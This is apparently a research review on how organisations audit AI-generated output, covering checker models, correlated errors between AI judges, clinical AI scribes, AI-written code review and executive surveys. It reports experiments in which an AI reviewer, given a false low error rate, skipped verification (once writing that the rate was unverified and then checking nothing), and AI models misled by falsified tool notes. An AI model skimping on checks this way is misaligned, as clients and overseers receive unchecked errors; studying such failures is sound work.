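Fox and colleagues built two versions of a checker that looks for facts missing from notes. The first worked in separate steps and flagged a note if any fact it had graded as critical was absent. It caught 25 per cent of notes with omissions, flagged 3 per cent of correct ones, and named the missing fact in each flag. The second put the whole procedure into one prompt and let the model reason. It caught 37 per cent, with 6 per cent false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost, but returned only a score. A judge that had the list of facts but still gave one overall score achieved only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from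 giving a separate verdict on each fact.

This is real progress from a very low base. If 400 of our hypothetical organisation's 10,000 documents had an omission, the single prompt would flag about 148 of them, along with 595 documents that had none. It would miss the other 252. Both methods nearly always failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when a doctor's conclusion mentioned a finding that the examination section no longer recorded. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases. The cut-off scores also stopped working on real notes from commercial products, so an organisation would have to set its own.

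### How hard a checker looks

A checker that can find errors may still not look for them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice as a search. If a document contains an error, the chance of finding it in V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Fixing a found error takes R minutes, and an error that gets out costs c minutes later. With an error rate of q, the expected total time per document, apart from drafting, is

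V + q(1 − e^(−V/k))R + qe^(−V/k)c

This is lowest when

V = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (c − R)

If the error rate is below q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is ten hours, so q₀ is about 0.85 per cent.

For our organisation's 4 per cent error rate, this formula gives a best checking time of 7.8 minutes per document, after which 0.85 per cent of documents still go out wrong. If a better drafting tool halves the error rate to 2 per cent, the best checking time falls to 4.3 minutes, but the share of documents that go out wrong stays the same. In this model, a better tool saves time but doesn't improve what clients receive until it is so good that nobody should check its output. Making errors quicker to find does reduce the share of wrong documents that clients receive.

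A reviewer who trusts the tool too much, believing the error rate is 0.4 per cent when it is 4 per cent, won't check at all. This saves about 8 minutes per document at first but loses about 19 minutes later.

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, with no human participants. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that a smaller model had drafted from US company filings. Each brief contained nine figures, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. Lijo told it in the prompt that each look-up took 3 minutes and that a missed error would lose ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs (27 minutes out of 600) contained an error.

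The true error rate was 30 per cent. When the prompt gave that rate, the reviewer checked and no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave 3 per cent instead, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs reached the imaginary client with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected every error it exposed by looking up a line, so wrong figures got through only when it had not looked up the lines that would have exposed them. The false rate caused this failure, because skipping the check would have been the right choice at 3 per cent, given the costs in the prompt.

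Telling the reviewing model to treat the stated error rate as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. When the prompt gave no error rate, it checked every line of all 20 drafts. A checker's prompt should probably leave out the drafting tool's track record.

The formula predicts that effort rises gradually with the error rate, but when the prompt gave the true rate, the model checked either everything or nothing in 96 per cent of reviews. The experiment also covers only one model, with costs that Lijo chose, so it is weak evidence about other AI checkers and provides no direct evidence about people.

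False reassurance from another tool can have a similar effect. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked AI models whether pieces of real program code contained a security flaw. They also gave the models notes from a conventional analysis program, some of which they had falsified. When the notes wrongly claimed that a safety check was present, the share of flaws one model caught fell from 75 to 64 per cent, and four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly claimed a check was missing did not have this effect. They made some models more accurate, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

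Telling the model to be sceptical of the notes seemed to work at first but failed on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show in the audit prompt which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be chance. Organisations that run several checkers in sequence should be wary of telling the second one that the first found no problems.

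### When checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 30 per cent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between:

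missed by both = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. For two checkers that each miss 30 per cent, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.21r. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and found an average r of 0.25 for false statements that the models accepted. With that r, the pair misses 14 per cent. In our organisation, a second checker would raise the number of bad documents caught from 280 to about 343 out of 400, but could also produce up to twice as many false alarms.

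Other studies have found higher correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the judges. The design effect, which reduces the effective size of a sample of similar documents, also applies to similar checkers, so nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these models were already old in 2026, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree with each other more when they are wrong.

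Correlations between pairs of systems can also understate how many errors all the systems miss. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent) wrong, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3 per cent. Litvak's results are cruder evidence of the same effect. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all eleven of his systems, but if the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error doing so would have been less than 2 per cent.

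The way an organisation combines its checkers also affects which errors it catches. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, in which models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. Pooling the checkers' findings keeps errors that only one checker noticed, which a majority vote would discard. This is why Litvak's pool did so well, but someone then has to sort out the false alarms.

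Choosing a second checker from a different developer, as is often suggested, helps less than one might expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Improving a checker's accuracy often reduces joint misses more than lowering the correlation does. By the formula, two checkers that each miss 30 per cent, with a correlation of 0.25, jointly miss 14 per cent. Cutting the correlation to 0.15 reduces this to 12 per cent, while replacing one checker with another that misses only 20 per cent reduces it to under 11 per cent.

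An organisation can find some of the errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "the fee rose" and "the fee did not rise". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test gives only a minimum estimate of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. The models also judged fixed statements, and the researchers warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

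### Computer-checked proof

Automated checking works best on mathematics written in a formal language. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however convincing it looks to a reader. Finding a proof can take an enormous amount of work, but checking it takes little computation, and an auditor can repeat the check without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

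People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. If an AI system writes a program that pays refunds, along with a proof that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, the program could still refund nobody or send the right amount to the wrong customer. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Anything can be proved about customers who are both under 18 and over 65, because there are none. The auditor therefore has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, but can leave checking the proof to the kernel.

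A recent case shows how much the wording of a result matters. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, among the open problems that AI agents have solved. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's computer-checked proof showed the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem allows such a force, but someone who read only that AI had solved Navier–Stokes might assume there was none. In November, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote about a later proof that needs no outside force. Chandra and colleagues also say that some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. The proof checker's kernel can verify such a proof, but someone with expertise still has to read the theorem.

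Few business documents can be audited this way, because no proof can establish what a client earned last year. A program can check some parts almost as rigorously by recalculating totals and percentages, or by comparing figures with their labels in the source, as the claim-to-evidence checker for research papers does. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, letting Claude run its own calculations raised the share of numerical errors it caught from 79 to 91 per cent. But an AI model still has to turn each sentence into a calculation, and if it picks the wrong one, the program will confirm the wrong thing.

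### When the answer key is wrong

All these catch rates depend on somebody knowing the right answers. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished physics problems, with solutions from experts in each area. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. Several answers initially marked wrong proved right after the experts corrected their own solutions. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

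*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale when physicists re-examined six widely used tests. On three of them, the physicists reviewed 152 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong at every attempt. The model was at fault in four. In the rest, the question or the reference solution was defective, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer. For example, one grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

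On four of the six tests, however, the physicists looked only at answers that the graders had marked wrong. A wrong answer that matched an error in the answer key, as one model's did in Ahuja's tests, would still have counted as correct. An auditor who investigates only the disagreements between a checker and the key will make the same mistake and overrate the checker.

Planted errors have this problem too. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs by hand and judged only 33 to be valid errors. If that share holds for the whole test, a perfect checker that ignored the invalid ones would have scored about 83 per cent, so their best system's 72 per cent may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

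The bigger danger for an organisation is that the documents it believes to be good may contain errors. Suppose it measures a checker's false alarm rate on ordinary documents that nobody has examined closely, and 4 per cent of them contain an error. If the checker catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct documents, it flags 3.8 per cent of this supposedly clean set, and the organisation records that figure as the false alarm rate. The checker then flags the same share of the month's 10,000 documents, which also have a 4 per cent error rate. The formula that corrects for false alarms subtracts one figure from the other, so the organisation estimates that there are no bad documents when there are 400. To avoid this, people have to check the "known good" documents against their sources first, including the ones that the checker passes.

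## Audits of AI output in working organisations

An organisation that audits its everyday AI output, unlike researchers who plant errors, doesn't know how many errors there are to find. It can count only those that someone notices in the outputs that someone examines. Hospitals have published some fairly detailed counts of this kind. Software companies have far more data, but most of it is about how people review AI-written code rather than whether the code was correct.

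### Clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the physician then edits and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of the drafts (4.7 per cent).

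The physicians found omissions in 18 per cent of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5 per cent. Another 9.3 per cent contained real information from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed, such as a spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's. The physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected. In 19 drafts (5.3 per cent), they gave at least one error a 4 or 5. One such draft falsely stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

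The physicians probably had some choice over which notes to rate. Taylor and colleagues asked each of them to evaluate ten drafts on each of two days, but do not describe a random draw. That would have produced 620 evaluations, but most physicians did fewer than 20 and one did none. This selection could have made serious errors look either more or less common than they were. Physicians might have skipped the form on hectic days, when the scribe may also do worse, or remembered it mainly when a draft annoyed them. If the 356 rated drafts had been a random sample, the serious errors in them would imply between 240 and 620 drafts with serious errors among the 7,545. Without a random draw, the true number could easily lie outside that range. Software could have picked the notes at random with little effort, and the form took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in.

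The physicians also had to recognise the errors from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, without comparing the draft with a transcript. If they noticed only half of the serious errors, the true rate would be nearly 11 per cent. All these figures describe drafts, and the pilot did not measure how many errors remained when the physicians signed.

The scribe's supplier did record how much physicians edited 960 of the notes. They changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 15 per cent of the notes untouched. The untouched notes may still have been reviewed. The physicians had no concerns about 68 per cent of the drafts they rated, so many of the untouched notes may have needed no changes. Heavy editing is also a poor sign of errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists found no fault with any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34 per cent of the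 words in the 21 of their notes that had editing data. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, warn that a low edit rate may mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias.

Results from different hospitals are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *For the record* cites a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent of sentences, which is not directly comparable with the 11.5 per cent figure. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucination. Wang and Wang cite a much higher rate from a study of rehabilitation discharge summaries, in which researchers sampled 11 summaries for safety and found errors in 9. This sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but the result is a good reason to check more summaries.

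### Emergency discharge notes

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) audited a smaller set of drafts against a better standard. They had built a language model to draft discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases, first from scratch and then by editing the model's drafts. The physicians worked in a virtual copy of the records system with no patients waiting, so the study was closer to a simulation than to an audit of live work.

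The researchers found omissions in six of the 50 drafts and an invented procedure in one, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention when they edited the draft, and the least experienced left it in. This fits the experiments in which experience helped reviewers, but one error is too few to estimate how often physicians catch such errors.

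For the six cases with omissions, Song and colleagues checked the 36 notes that physicians had written without AI. Of these, 21 left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items were minor. That is plausible, but people also forget important things, and in the other 15 notes the physician thought the item worth including. The comparison is still useful because the Davis pilot had no equivalent. In that pilot, an omission was anything the physician would have included when writing the note alone, so items the physician would also have left out could not count.

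Three other physicians then scored the notes without knowing how each had been produced. On a five-point scale for correctness, the unedited drafts averaged 4.45, the edited ones 4.38 and the manual ones 4.20. The raters often disagreed about correctness, so the small gap between edited and unedited drafts may mean little. An organisation that looked only at these averages might decide that editing was not worth the time, and would then have sent out the note about the splint unedited.

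### AI-written code

A developer usually submits a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main code. Pull-request software logs every comment, approval and reversal, so researchers can study reviews without asking anyone to fill in a form.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company, and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers came close after ten months, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was by then handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without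 comment. Yet the rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, as did fixes after merging.

The flat reversal rate is only partly reassuring. With twice as many changes, it still means about twice as many reversals. Developers also reverse only changes that someone has found to be faulty, so if people check each change less closely, the rate can stay flat while more faults remain in the code.

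A much larger study, a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents. According to Woodruff's summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), reviewers took longer and wrote more comments after adoption, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff infers that reviewers are catching the weaker changes, and withdraws an earlier claim that most teams rubber-stamp AI code. He notes that these firms all pay to have their engineering work analysed, so they are probably more disciplined than most.

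*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites less favourable data from the vendor Faros AI on teams that use AI heavily. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites DORA, Google's study of software delivery, which found that organisations using more AI delivered faster but less stably. The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the instability.

| Study | Data | Pull requests | Review | Defects |
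| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | One company | Nearly doubled per engineer | Twice the load per reviewer, more approvals without comment | Reversal rate flat |
| Chen and Stratton, summarised by Woodruff | 655 firms | Up 36% | 56% longer from submission to approval, 39% more comments per change | Bug reports flat |
| Faros AI, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* | 1,255 teams | Up 98% | Review time up 91% | Bugs up 9% |

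Whether AI-written code looks better or worse depends on how bugs are measured. If Faros counted bugs and pull requests for the same teams, bugs per pull request fell by about 45 per cent. The average pull request was also two and a half times as large, so bugs per line fell even further. But the total number of bugs, which is what users experience, rose.

Pull requests are also a poor measure of how much software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that most of the gain from AI coding tools disappears before release, which they attribute to human bottlenecks. *Beyond Code Generation* cites their figures for autonomous agents: 180 per cent more saved code changes but only 30 per cent more releases. Review is one likely bottleneck. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that developers at Meta submitted 51 per cent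 more changes a month over the past year and that the typical change roughly doubled in length, while the share that reviewers reached within 24 hours fell.

The best figure for how often reviewers approve code without comment comes from a vendor and covers code written by people as well as AI. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) analysed 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories. Of the approvals, 62 per cent contained no words, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same repositories in 2022. In team repositories, developers merged one in three pull requests without any approval. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers about each change, so it has an interest in these numbers. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Reviewsaur found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the change, fewer than one for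 every 150 merged pull requests.

Outages have led some companies to review AI-written code more closely. Futurism, relaying a report in the *Financial Times*, describes an Amazon briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the features of a series of recent incidents. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-generated code had caused outages at their company, which now requires senior approval for all such code, though one interview can't show how common these rules are.

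A rule like that would be hard to follow at the company He and colleagues studied, because it would send about 90 per cent of changes to senior staff. Seniority may also be the wrong test. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 83 per cent of the reviews, and a senior engineer from another team might have to learn it first. Organisations would probably do better to require extra approval for changes that could do a lot of damage, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

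### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Bug reports and reversals reveal little about code that works today but will be hard to maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a project's maintainers would merge an AI system's change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder version from October. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. The AI agent receives an informal request, and the benchmark scores its change against a list of criteria. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and otherwise the score is a weighted total.

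Many of the criteria concern omissions. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the part described has followed the request literally, but a good maintainer would want both fixed.

The best score in October was 45.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 5.5. The score reflects both how often a model passes all the blocking criteria and how many points it earns when it does, so it isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. For example, a model that passed all the blocking criteria in 70 per cent of tasks and earned 65 per cent of the points on those would score 45.5 per cent. The score also depends on how demanding the maintainers are. Between the previous version of the test and this one, Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6 to 45.5 per cent, and another model, Kimi K3, fell from 44.2 to 17.7 per cent.

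FrontierCode tests AI agents working alone, so it can't measure how much bad code gets past reviewers and into products. But while building it, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, often found subtle problems that human review had missed in the projects' original solutions. The reference solution differs from the project's own in 80 per cent of the tasks. In one case, an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in the project's code. An audit based on approvals and reversals would have counted that code as good until somebody found the flaw.

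### Amazon's product listings

Amazon has AI systems do most of the checking of its catalogue because there are far too many listings for people to read, and a mistake in most of them does little harm. Amazon describes a set-up in which some AI models generate product data and others evaluate it. A supervisor agent has specialised tools and a knowledge base that changes as the system learns. Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings* explains that engineers had to expose the language model to the catalogue's structure and vocabulary before it could find and correct wrong product attributes, including ones too complicated for simpler software.

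Amazon's *Going beyond AI assistants* also describes an automated system for experiments and a workflow that includes human reviewers. The experiments test different combinations of models, prompts and workflows to find those that improve business results, including cost. Amazon can therefore improve the process that writes the listings without anyone reading most of them.

A second model is a cheap filter, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Experiments can expose some of these errors, since a confusing description will probably reduce sales. But a listing that wrongly calls a jacket waterproof could raise sales until customers start returning it. A retailer that chose its prompts by sales alone would favour this error, so it also needs to count returns and complaints and check a random sample of listings against the products.

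### Unrecorded errors and unperformed reviews

A logged approval shows that someone clicked a button, but not that they reviewed the output. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that human review of AI-drafted notes protects patients only if reviewers are competent and actually do the review, and that published evidence establishes neither. Wang and Wang want hospitals to specify who reviews which output and when, and then to audit both random and high-risk cases. Only 8 of the 17 studies in their review reported whether people followed the process as intended.

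An organisation that rechecks a sample of approved outputs should also recheck some that nobody approved. Reviewsaur reports that developers merged a third of team pull requests without approval, and a sample drawn from the approval log would include none of them.

If two people check the same sample independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second person found half of the first person's errors, so their 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 30. Together they found 25, so both missed about five. If both tend to miss the same errors, as human and AI reviewers often do, the true number missed will be higher.

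### How the three fields differ

The editing times in the table come from *For the record* and from Song and colleagues, both from simulations. The other entries are judgements.

| | Clinical notes | Code | Product listings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of checking | Half a minute for a short discharge note, 4.5 minutes for a scribe's note | Depends on the size of the change and on finding someone who knows the code | Very low for an AI check, much higher if someone has to examine the product |
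| Speed of feedback | Often slow, since an error may surface only when another clinician relies on the note | Minutes for automated tests, hours for many outages, years for some security flaws | Days or weeks, through sales, returns and complaints |
| Harm per error | Usually slight, sometimes serious for one patient | Usually slight, but one change can affect every user | Usually a refund, more if the listing gives safety information |

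An organisation can leave more checking until after release if it can find and reverse errors before they do much harm. A software company can review easily reversible changes more lightly because it can release them to a few users, watch for problems and undo them quickly. A change that might delete customers' data needs closer review before release. A retailer can correct most listings before they do much damage. A hospital can correct a note, but it can't undo treatment based on it, and it may never learn that the note was wrong.

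Hospitals therefore have the strongest case for both careful review and random audits. Editing all 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot at 4.5 minutes each would have taken about 570 hours. Comparing a random sample of 300 notes with their recordings would have taken another 100 hours, even at 20 minutes each. The hospital would have to draw that sample promptly, before the recordings were deleted. AI scribes differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and *For the record* describes automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate.

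## What surveys and interviews say about checking

Few organisations publish audits like the Davis pilot, so most figures on checking come from surveys in which people describe their own workplaces. Nobody verifies the answers, and respondents may not know how often the output is wrong if their organisation rarely checks it.

### Confident executives and escaped errors

Workiva, which sells software for producing auditable company reports, published *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* in August 2026. It gives results from a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives, which FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* dates to May. Of the executives, 84 per cent were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, but 26 per cent said that internal audits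 had found AI errors that reached outside audiences or board members.

Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 45 per cent of the executives were very confident in AI output in an annual report and 39 per cent were somewhat confident, which the article calls "likely a false confidence". At least 10 per cent must have both expressed confidence and reported escaped errors, because 84 and 26 add up to 110. The two answers are compatible. If a company issues 10,000 documents a year and 0.1 per cent of them contain errors, an executive could truthfully report both high accuracy and escaped errors.

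The 26 per cent probably understates how many companies have released AI output containing errors. An executive could report such an error only if an internal audit had found it and the executive had heard about it. The other 74 per cent may include many companies that never audited their AI output.

Some coverage misreported the result. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that the audits caught mistakes before they reached outsiders, which is the opposite of what Workiva reported. Associations Now (2026) attributed the 26 per cent to all respondents instead of to the executives.

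IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of executives in Europe and the Middle East said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership. According to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026), the polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in September 2026 and asked about the previous year. Among executives whose organisations had such an incident, 40 per cent said their organisation had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response.

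"Reached the board" means different things in the two surveys. In Workiva's, directors received wrong information. In IBM's, managers told senior leaders that something had gone wrong, as a well-run company should. An "incident" could also be a data leak with no faulty document involved. The 80 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many companies sent out bad output.

### Suspected errors in finance

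The software company Macabacus surveyed its own users, who work in investment banking, private equity and similar fields, and published the results in September 2026. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38 per cent were confident that none had. The headline presents individuals' beliefs as a fact about firms and omits the internal decision-makers.

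Many of the 62 per cent were only guessing, and described the situation as "probably, but no one noticed". Randall puts the share who were guessing at 46 per cent, but it is unclear whether that means 46 per cent of this group or of all respondents. If it means this group, about 33 per cent of all respondents had more than a suspicion, but if it means all respondents, only 16 per cent did. Randall says that Macabacus has 75,000 users but not how many replied, and users who had been embarrassed by an AI error may have been keener to answer.

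Macabacus also asked what would make respondents more confident in AI content. The most popular answers were a full audit trail (27 per cent), mandatory human review (27 per cent) and automatic verification inside the tools they already use (25 per cent). In asking this, Macabacus assumed that people want more confidence. The last answer also describes the sort of product Macabacus could sell, since its software runs inside Microsoft 365.

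Other sponsors have similar interests. Accounting Today lists several surveys that found both high confidence and evidence of problems. In one by Schellman, an accounting firm, 74 per cent of AI governance professionals thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, while 65 per cent reported incidents or near-misses in the past two years. In another, by the data extraction company Parseur, 88 per cent of US business leaders were confident in the data feeding their analytics and AI systems, but 69 per cent found errors in data taken from documents at least sometimes. Sponsors choose the questions and which answers to present together, and a company that sells a remedy has little reason to publicise a survey that found no problem. The individual answers may still be honest.

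### How much output people check

The best-known figures on how much AI output organisations check are fairly old, from a McKinsey report of March 2025. In the survey, cited in Accounting Today's *Humans*, 27 per cent of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees review all of its content before use. A similar share said that employees check 20 per cent or less. AI Native Landscape, a digest of survey results, adds that professional services firms strongly favour full review, presumably because their clients can sue them.

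For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. They asked, among other things, whether organisations had determined how and when outputs need human validation. That is a much easier test to pass, because a company that has decided to check one document in a hundred could say yes.

Written policies seem to be rarer than checking. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) cites a dataset of 3,000 companies, 12 per cent of which had policies on human oversight of AI. In BSI's own 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders, 35 per cent said they formally assess how well their AI systems perform. BSI sells AI certification and training, which its report recommends. Macabacus found that only 23 per cent of firms had what it counts as comprehensive guardrails, including accuracy checks and structured review, yet 85 per cent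 of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. Many people apparently check by their own methods, which their employers could not describe to an auditor.

Executives can't accurately estimate how much AI output staff review unless they know which output came from AI. Accounting Today cites a study by the accounting firm EisnerAmper in which only about 22 per cent of professionals said they get permission before using AI. David Wood, an accounting professor quoted in the same article, thinks most mistakes will come from AI use that employees don't disclose. If he is right, surveys of executives miss the work that most needs checking.

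### Whom people blame

Survey results on blame are even less consistent. Those in the table come from CIO Dive, ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), WICPA's *92% of CFOs, finance executives feel pressure to show ROI from AI* (2026), Startups Magazine, and Tech.co's *Business Leaders Can’t Agree on Who’s to Blame for AI Mistakes*. ISACA is an association of IT audit and security professionals. CIO stands for chief information officer and CTO for chief technology officer.

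| Survey | Respondents | Whom they held responsible | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8x8, July 2026 | Over 2,500 technology executives in five countries | The CIO, more than half | CIO Dive |
| ISACA, 2026 | IT audit and security professionals | Board or executives 28%, CIO or CTO 18%, head of information security 13%, don't know 20% | ISACA |
| Avalara, July 2026 | 1,505 senior finance executives | No one or unclear 23% | WICPA |
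| Asana | Workers, about failures of AI agents | The user 20%, IT teams 18%, the agent's creator 9%, no one or don't know 39% | Startups Magazine |
| Tech.co | 69 business leaders | The employee alone 32% | Tech.co |

Survey answers about who is responsible for AI errors depend heavily on the question asked. Tech.co described a manager who lets an employee use ChatGPT for an important task, then asked whether the tool, the employee or the manager was responsible for an error. It did not mention the company or ChatGPT's developer. ISACA asked who was ultimately responsible, while 8x8 asked who gets held responsible in practice. The answers to these two questions can differ, because a board can be ultimately responsible for an error that gets the CIO fired.

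In three of these surveys, between 20 and 39 per cent of respondents could not name anyone. Confusion extends to senior management. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of board members but only 34 per cent of top executives found it consistently clear who makes decisions about AI. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* (Gerut, 2026) reports an earlier survey of 108 executives and directors, in which 90 per cent of board members thought top executives and the people who report to them should lead on AI. This may explain the gap, since the matter may look clear to directors because they have assigned it to somebody else.

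Making someone accountable for AI output does little if that person can't see the work. Samuel Wilson, the chief executive of 8x8, told CIO Dive that CIOs often don't know about all the AI tools their company uses and often don't choose the suppliers or set up the audit trail. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) finds that most enterprises have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens after an incident.

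In research described by Rogelberg (2026) in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, people were more likely to blame AI for mistakes when their company presented it as an "employee".

### Interviews with small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria

Surveys seldom explain why people check one document and not another. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the interviews took place from July to October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. All of them used generative AI for work at least three times a week, and seven came from one Kenyan law firm. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools.

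People checked a draft mainly because they might have to defend it to someone outside the business. A sales and marketing lead looked up evidence even for answers that seemed right, in case someone challenged them. A partner at the law firm refused to rely on ChatGPT for legal research because nobody had promised to keep it up to date with new legislation from Parliament. Tools that search the web have since weakened that objection, but a lawyer still has to know whether the search found the current law.

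Abdulhamid and colleagues use the term "release work" for what staff do to make a draft safe to send. At the law firm, a librarian compared legislation with the official gazette and the government printer's versions. Others looked up facts on Google or industry websites. The sales lead found that the links ChatGPT gave as sources led to missing pages and had to find real ones.

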